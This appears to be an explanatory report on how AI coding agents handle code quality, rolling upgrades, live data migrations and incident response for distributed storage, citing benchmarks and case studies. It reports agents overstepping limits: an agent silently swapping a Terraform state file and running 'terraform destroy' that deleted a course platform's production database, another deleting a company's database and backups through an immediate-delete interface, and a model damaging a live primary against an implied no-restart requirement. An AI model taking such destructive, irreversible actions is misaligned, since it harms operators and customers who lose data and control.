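Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with complexity 12 and ten 16-line functions, each with complexity 3. The large function weighs 12 × √100 = 120, and the small ones weigh 3 × √16 = 12 each, or 120 together, so erosion is 120/240 = 0.5. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code.

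Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one case, Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled seven options with nearly identical pairs of branches instead of writing one helper function for all of them. Across all attempts, the average cost per checkpoint more than doubled from the first checkpoint to the last.

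The researchers also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, where it also rose about five times as fast per step. The speed comparison is rough because a new feature changes erosion much more in a small program than in a large, established project. Some newer models write leaner code. In its best run, GPT-6 Astra produced code with a verbosity of 0.16, slightly below the GitHub average of 0.19, but its erosion was still 0.56.

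It's less clear that erosion causes failures. In one experiment, a prompt told three GPT models to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If messy code were the main reason for the failures, cleaner code should have helped. But the problems have only three to eight checkpoints, and the harm might appear only after hundreds of changes. No experiment here lasted long enough to test this.

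### When old and new versions run together

A team could update one of *SlopCodeBench*'s programs by stopping it and starting the new version. The nine-machine store has to keep serving customers, so its operator would use a rolling upgrade, replacing the software on one machine at a time. If something goes wrong, the operator can pause the upgrade or roll it back, as *A Comprehensive Feature Comparison Study of Open-Source Container Orchestration Frameworks* (2020) explains. *Middleware-based Database Replication* (2007) adds that the old and new versions must still be able to communicate during the upgrade.

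Versions that can communicate may still handle the same request differently. Suppose the new version of the store adds the identifiers that let it recognize and skip a resent put. The operator has upgraded A, but B and C still run the old version, which ignores identifiers. A client resends a put after another client has changed the same key.

| Log entry | A (new version) | B and C (old version) |
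|---|---|---|
| Put 1 under x | x = 1 | x = 1 |
| Put 2 under x | x = 2 | x = 2 |
| Put 1 under x, resent | Skips it, so x = 2 | x = 1 |

All three replicas executed the same log in the same order, but their data now differ. If A is the leader, clients read 2, and if B takes over, they read 1. A test in which all three replicas run the same version, old or new, would not reveal this disagreement.

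One solution is to release the new version with its new rule switched off, so it behaves like the old one. Once every replica runs the new version, the leader adds a log entry that switches the rule on, and all replicas start following the rule at that point in the log. The operator can safely return to the old version before that entry but not after it. An agent could easily miss this, because a specification of the finished feature might not mention the period when only some machines have it.

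The number of combinations to test grows with every release. In a group of three replicas, one or two may have the new version, and the leader may run either version, so each pair of versions gives four cases. Twelve releases have 11 adjacent pairs, or 44 cases. In November 2026, Cockroach Labs announced that CockroachDB 26.4 would support skip-level upgrades, which let customers skip a version. Allowing the store to skip one version would add ten pairs, for a total of 84 cases. Old client software adds more cases, and it can be harder to replace than the servers because it runs on many more machines.

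As of December 2026, no published study appears to test whether coding agents can handle rolling upgrades. A-greement can't undergo one because its replicas can't restart. OSFoundry's agents added features to a working operating system, and Zhang and colleagues note that old and new mechanisms in such a system may have to coexist for years. When a rule in the specification changes, OSFoundry updates the other modules that depend on it. But those modules all belong to one version on one machine, and a rolling upgrade also needs rules for how two versions behave together.

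Two sources offer a little evidence about the related problem of old data. One problem in *SlopCodeBench* requires a program that works with three versions of its own data format, but only one copy of the program runs at a time. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes a tool for teams of Claude Code agents. The tool updates its files through a chain of scripts, one for each new version. Two early releases in a row shipped without their scripts and broke the chain. The release process now blocks any version whose script is missing or has invalid syntax, but that check can't show whether the script converts the data correctly.

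Existing techniques can test mixed versions. A deterministic simulator could run the old version on some machines and the new one on others, upgrade the machines in a random order while injecting crashes, and check that the replicas still agree. Agents could write much of this test, but someone would have to think to ask for it and keep a runnable copy of every version that customers might still have.

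## Moving live data and running the service

A rolling upgrade leaves the data where it is, but replacing an older system with the nine-machine store means moving the data while customers keep changing it. Suppose the old system holds 24 million rows, each with a key and a value.

### Seven steps and a way back

The usual method keeps the data in both systems for a while. Willison, in *Online migrations at scale*, points to a 2017 description by the payments company Stripe: write to the old and new tables, switch the reads, switch the writes, then remove the old data. Stripe later built a sharded database service with such moves at its core. With the copying and checking spelled out, the steps are:

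| Step | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Send every write to both systems. The old one still answers customers. | Yes, by stopping the extra writes. |
| 2. Copy the existing data to the new system. | Yes, by deleting the copy. |
| 3. Compare the systems and repair the new one. | Yes, by copying again. |
| 4. Send test reads to the new system and check its answers without using them. | Yes, by stopping them. |
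| 5. Let the new system answer customers, but keep the old one up to date. | Yes, though customers may have acted on wrong answers. |
| 6. Stop updating the old system. | Only by copying all later writes back. |
| 7. Delete the old data. | Only from a backup. |

Tools such as Cockroach Labs' MOLT automate much of steps 2 and 3, but the first two steps can interfere with each other. Suppose the copying program reads x = 1 from the old system, and a client then sets x to 2 in both systems. If the program then writes 1 to the new system, it overwrites the newer value. The program can avoid this by writing only keys that the new system lacks. But if the client had deleted x, the program would bring it back, so the new system also has to keep a record of deletions until copying finishes.

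Writing to both systems also recreates the problem that consensus solves, because the old and new systems may apply simultaneous writes in different orders. ScyllaDB, a database company, mentions an alternative called change data capture, in which the new system receives the old one's changes. If the new system applies them in the order the old one made them, the two can't end up with different orders.

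The comparison in step 3 has to cover every row. A copy that is 99.99% correct leaves 24,000,000 × 0.0001 = 2,400 wrong rows, and counting rows won't reveal them if every row is present. If the errors are scattered at random, a team needs to check about 30,000 rows for a 95% chance of seeing even one, and all 24 million to find the rest. It must also recheck any row that differs, because a recent write may have reached only one system so far. In *Backfills should fail in minutes, not days*, Keleher advises trying a large copy on a subset of the data first, so that each correction takes less time.

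Teams can also lose the ability to roll back earlier than they realize. A guide by the hosting company Render to moving from SQLite to PostgreSQL, a database that runs as a separate server, recommends writing to both databases for 24 to 48 hours before comparing them. It warns that writes may be 20% to 40% slower during the migration. After the switch, the guide recommends that the team stop writing to SQLite, then wait seven days before removing the code that did so. Keeping that code offers little protection because SQLite is out of date as soon as the double writes stop, so going back a day later would lose a day of customers' writes.

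A failed switch can be a fairly small problem if the team can switch back. *Upgrading a 56TB database* (Sutton, 2026) describes a move at Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other companies and has no quiet hours. To make the move smaller, the team left the old jobs behind and moved new jobs and 1.23 terabytes of central data. The first switch failed, and the team tried again the same evening.

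### From SQLite to PostgreSQL in six days

Agents did much of the work in a smaller migration in November 2026, which moved Agent Swarm, an open-source tool for running groups of agents, from SQLite to PostgreSQL. Its production data was in one SQLite file that had grown to 87 gigabytes, and one long SQL statement could stall the whole service. This account comes from the vendor's own log, *SQLite to PostgreSQL in 6 Days* (Agent Swarm, 2026).

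On Friday, November 20, co-founder Taras Yarema and Dani, who runs Agent Swarm at another company, agreed that the software would support both databases and that every end-to-end test had to pass on both. They hoped to finish before Christmas. Yarema wrote a prompt with 18 numbered decisions and conditions for stopping. Dani's swarm wrote the PostgreSQL storage engine over the weekend, pausing once to ask for instructions, and by Sunday both versions passed the full test suite.

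The team copied the 24 million rows three times. The first two copies were rehearsals, one on a restored backup of production and the other into the database that would go live. Between the rehearsals, a simulation exposed a 15-minute hang, and the copying tool began listing every row that PostgreSQL rejected. Rejections are expected because SQLite by default lets a number column hold text and PostgreSQL doesn't. A rejected row is easier to deal with than one that PostgreSQL accepts with the wrong value.

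The swarm stopped on Wednesday for the final copy, and production started on PostgreSQL at 01:44 on Thursday. The team apparently accepted some downtime instead of using double writes. This made the copy much simpler because no data could change during it, but many storage services can't interrupt service to their customers.

The first log entry after the switch, at 01:46, was the error "Out of shared memory", which PostgreSQL typically reports when transactions hold more locks than it has room to track. SQLite has no equivalent limit, and a test suite can easily pass without reaching PostgreSQL's. That night, the coding agent also dealt with a script that the conversion had missed and two checks that let everything through when they broke.

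People had set the rules, settled design questions, planned the data move and approved the switch. Yarema answered two questions by phone that night and went to sleep, leaving the agent to write a report for the morning. This case is good evidence that agents can do most of the labor of such a move, but weaker evidence about moving a sharded store, because all the old data was in one file and the service could go offline during the move.

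### Large code migrations

Google and Amazon have published far larger figures, but mostly for code migrations, which adapt programs to a different processor, language or library. If a changed program fails, its owners can usually return to the previous version, and customers' data stays where it was.

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations by three developers over 12 months. A language model wrote about 74% of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations.

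Google is also adapting its code to run on Arm processors as well as x86 ones. According to *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025), the job consists largely of simple, repetitive tasks, such as updating build scripts, and AI can increasingly help with them. In a December 2026 update to their post on the project, Ranganathan and Dobson (2025) write that Google has converted about 60,000 packages, twice as many as in October 2025. These packages account for about 75% of Google's server processor time. People and conventional tools did part of this work, so the total doesn't measure what agents achieved.

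Agents have also taken on harder conversions. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that moves AI models from one software library, TensorFlow, to another, JAX. A planner divides the work among coding agents, and AI judges assess code that has no tests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that agents and engineers working together finished one complex migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier (TechSpot, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*).

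Human testing could still become a bottleneck in such work because it requires specialists, according to a Google paper covered in heise online's *Google Ads rebuilds itself with AI*.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says its migration service processed 4.5 billion lines of code in 12 months, though not all of it necessarily went into use. For standard upgrades, such as moving to a newer version of Java, AWS advertises an "efficacy rate" of up to 85%. Its customer Air Canada reports 90% for an upgrade of thousands of small programs. A 90% rate is useful for code because the remaining programs can often stay on the old version until someone fixes them. A data migration with the same rate would leave 2.4 million of the 24 million rows wrong.

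### Finding faults in a running system

Once the store is live, somebody has to notice faults, find their causes and repair them. Engineers call this site reliability engineering. *DDBench* tests whether agents can repair a distributed system's source code, whereas site reliability benchmarks give them a system that is already malfunctioning.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 such problems. Each runs real applications and databases on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines, and then introduces a fault. The agent can read measurements, logs and request traces, and run commands that change the system. It first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades with a nine-question checklist. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the grader agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. The agent then attempts a repair, and a program checks whether the system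 has recovered.

Some runs also contain noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault. Across all problems, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7% of runs without noise and 53.7% with it. Agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, even when it was noise.

The researchers took 34 problems from two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and created 13 with new kinds of failure. The rest resembled the older ones.

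| Agent | Older problems | Older, with noise | New failures | New, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 52.0% | 28.2% | 48.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 45.1% | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 51.0% | 15.4% | 17.9% |

*Share of runs with a correct diagnosis and a successful repair.*

Clark and colleagues emphasize how much worse the agents did on new failures. But each figure for new failures comes from only 39 runs, and two of the three agents did better on them with noise than without it, probably by chance. With noise, Claude Code's score hardly fell on new failures. The evidence for a large drop is therefore strong for Stratus and Codex but mixed for Claude Code.

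The individual failures are more informative for a storage service. In one problem, reads from a disk occasionally failed. Stratus and Claude Code both blamed the application, and neither proposed checking the operating system's disk messages or the disk's health report. If agents ran the nine-machine store this way, they might keep changing correct code while a disk deteriorated.

The agents also struggled with metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the original trigger is gone. In one example, an application receives 3,000 requests per second, gives up on each attempt after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A short burst of processor load makes requests time out. If every attempt then fails, the application faces about 93,000 attempts per second, which keeps it overloaded. No agent identified both the retry settings and the shortage of capacity as causes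 of such a failure.

Even after a wrong diagnosis, agents repaired the system 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the agent and the noise. A restart can be enough. Clark and colleagues cite a finding that a program that just kept restarting components could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems. In a data store, a restart might clear the symptom but leave the fault to return later.

Newer models have been tested on a separate version of ITBench that covers only diagnosis. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives agents saved records of 59 Kubernetes incidents and asks which components caused each one. An agent that misses any cause scores zero. One that finds them all loses points for also naming innocent components, so naming two real causes and two innocent components scores 50%. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, at $5.38 per task. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led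 Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%. The agents can't try a repair or request another measurement, so the test leaves out much of what an engineer does during an incident.

A single case with a more recent model supports the same conclusion. *DiagDBench* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a PostgreSQL database slowed by a long-running transaction and repeated background jobs. Over ten rounds, the agent inspected locks, cleaned up sessions and refreshed the database's statistics. These standard remedies improved performance only modestly.

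### Practicing on a copy

An obvious precaution is to try each change on a copy of production first. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) tested this with two-machine PostgreSQL clusters, each with a primary that accepts writes and a replica that copies them. Frontier models had to make changes while the clusters handled traffic.

Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but in all five attempts at one task it broke an implied requirement that the database not restart. Three attempts damaged the live primary. The other two stopped during rehearsal only because they exceeded a threshold the model had set.

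PostgresAI proposes a process in which one model suggests a change, an ordinary program rehearses it on a copy of the database, and a second model reviews the results before the program applies the change. When the company replayed the models' earlier changes, the process blocked 12 of 13 harmful ones and approved 377 of the 378 others. These results may be somewhat optimistic, since the company tested the process on cases it had already studied, and it also sells tools for copying databases.

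The remaining problem is that a copy can differ from production in exactly the way that matters:

- **Traffic.** A change to a table may have to wait for a slow report to finish, and later requests then queue behind the change. If the report takes ten minutes and the table gets 200 requests per second, 120,000 requests pile up. On a copy where nobody is running the report, the change finishes at once.
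- **Size.** Deleting a table takes milliseconds if it has 128 rows. Deleting one of 5.1 tebibytes can stall the replica.
- **Other machines.** Grok 4.7 removed indexes that looked unused on the primary, but customers' reads on the replica depended on them.

A rehearsal can also give false confidence. GLM-5.3 approved a change after it ran quickly on a small table, though it would lock a table in production for a dangerously long time. A more faithful copy would catch more of these errors. For the nine-machine store, though, that copy would need a similar amount of data and similar traffic on several machines, which costs almost as much as a second service. Agent Swarm could rehearse with all its data because 87 gigabytes is easy to copy.

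### How an agent deleted a course database

In February 2026, an agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Fortune (2026) reported the case, and Alexey Grigorev, the engineer responsible, describes it in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on the blog alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a state file that records the infrastructure it manages.

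1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore assumed that nothing existed and began creating duplicates.
2. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file, which described the real course platform.
3. The agent unpacked that file and put it in place of the current one, which Grigorev didn't notice.
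4. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and let it run.

The command deleted the real database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. One table had 1,943,200 rows.

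Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. Claude had advised keeping his new project separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now runs every Terraform command himself, keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage and tests each day that a backup can be restored.

Two months later, an agent caused similar damage at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent deleted the production database and its backups with one request, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the hosting company, Railway, let people undo deletions made through its website for 48 hours. The agent instead used a programming interface that deleted data immediately.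 Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to that interface.

### What a team can't take back

These recoveries depended on copies that the agents couldn't reach. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much such protections matter by giving six small models risky tasks, such as cleaning up test data, on nine kinds of database. With no backups prepared, the models caused no permanent losses in 432 trials on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, but caused them in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. More than half of all losses affected only a spare copy of one table.

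In a separate test, scripts made 22 typical mistakes on four databases that had the minimum backups their vendors recommend. The researchers could undo every loss of protected rows. Stronger models might make fewer mistakes than the small ones in the study, but the damage from a deletion doesn't depend on who or what issued the command.

Replication wouldn't protect the nine-machine store from such a deletion, because the deletion would be a valid entry in the log and all three replicas would carry it out. If the last backup dates from 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the data at 11 p.m., customers lose 21 hours of writes even after the backup is restored, unless the store has also saved its later changes elsewhere.

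Agents also get far less practice at this work than at coding. A simulated crash takes seconds, and an agent can repeat it thousands of times. A migration that follows Render's schedule takes at least eight days, so a team running migrations back to back could complete at most about 45 in a year, and few companies would let an agent learn by failing at them.

Some mistakes are discovered only after they can no longer be fixed. Suppose the team deletes the old system a week after the switch and keeps its backups for 30 days. If one of the 2,400 wrong rows belongs to a customer who looks at it once a year, every correct copy may be gone before anyone notices the error.
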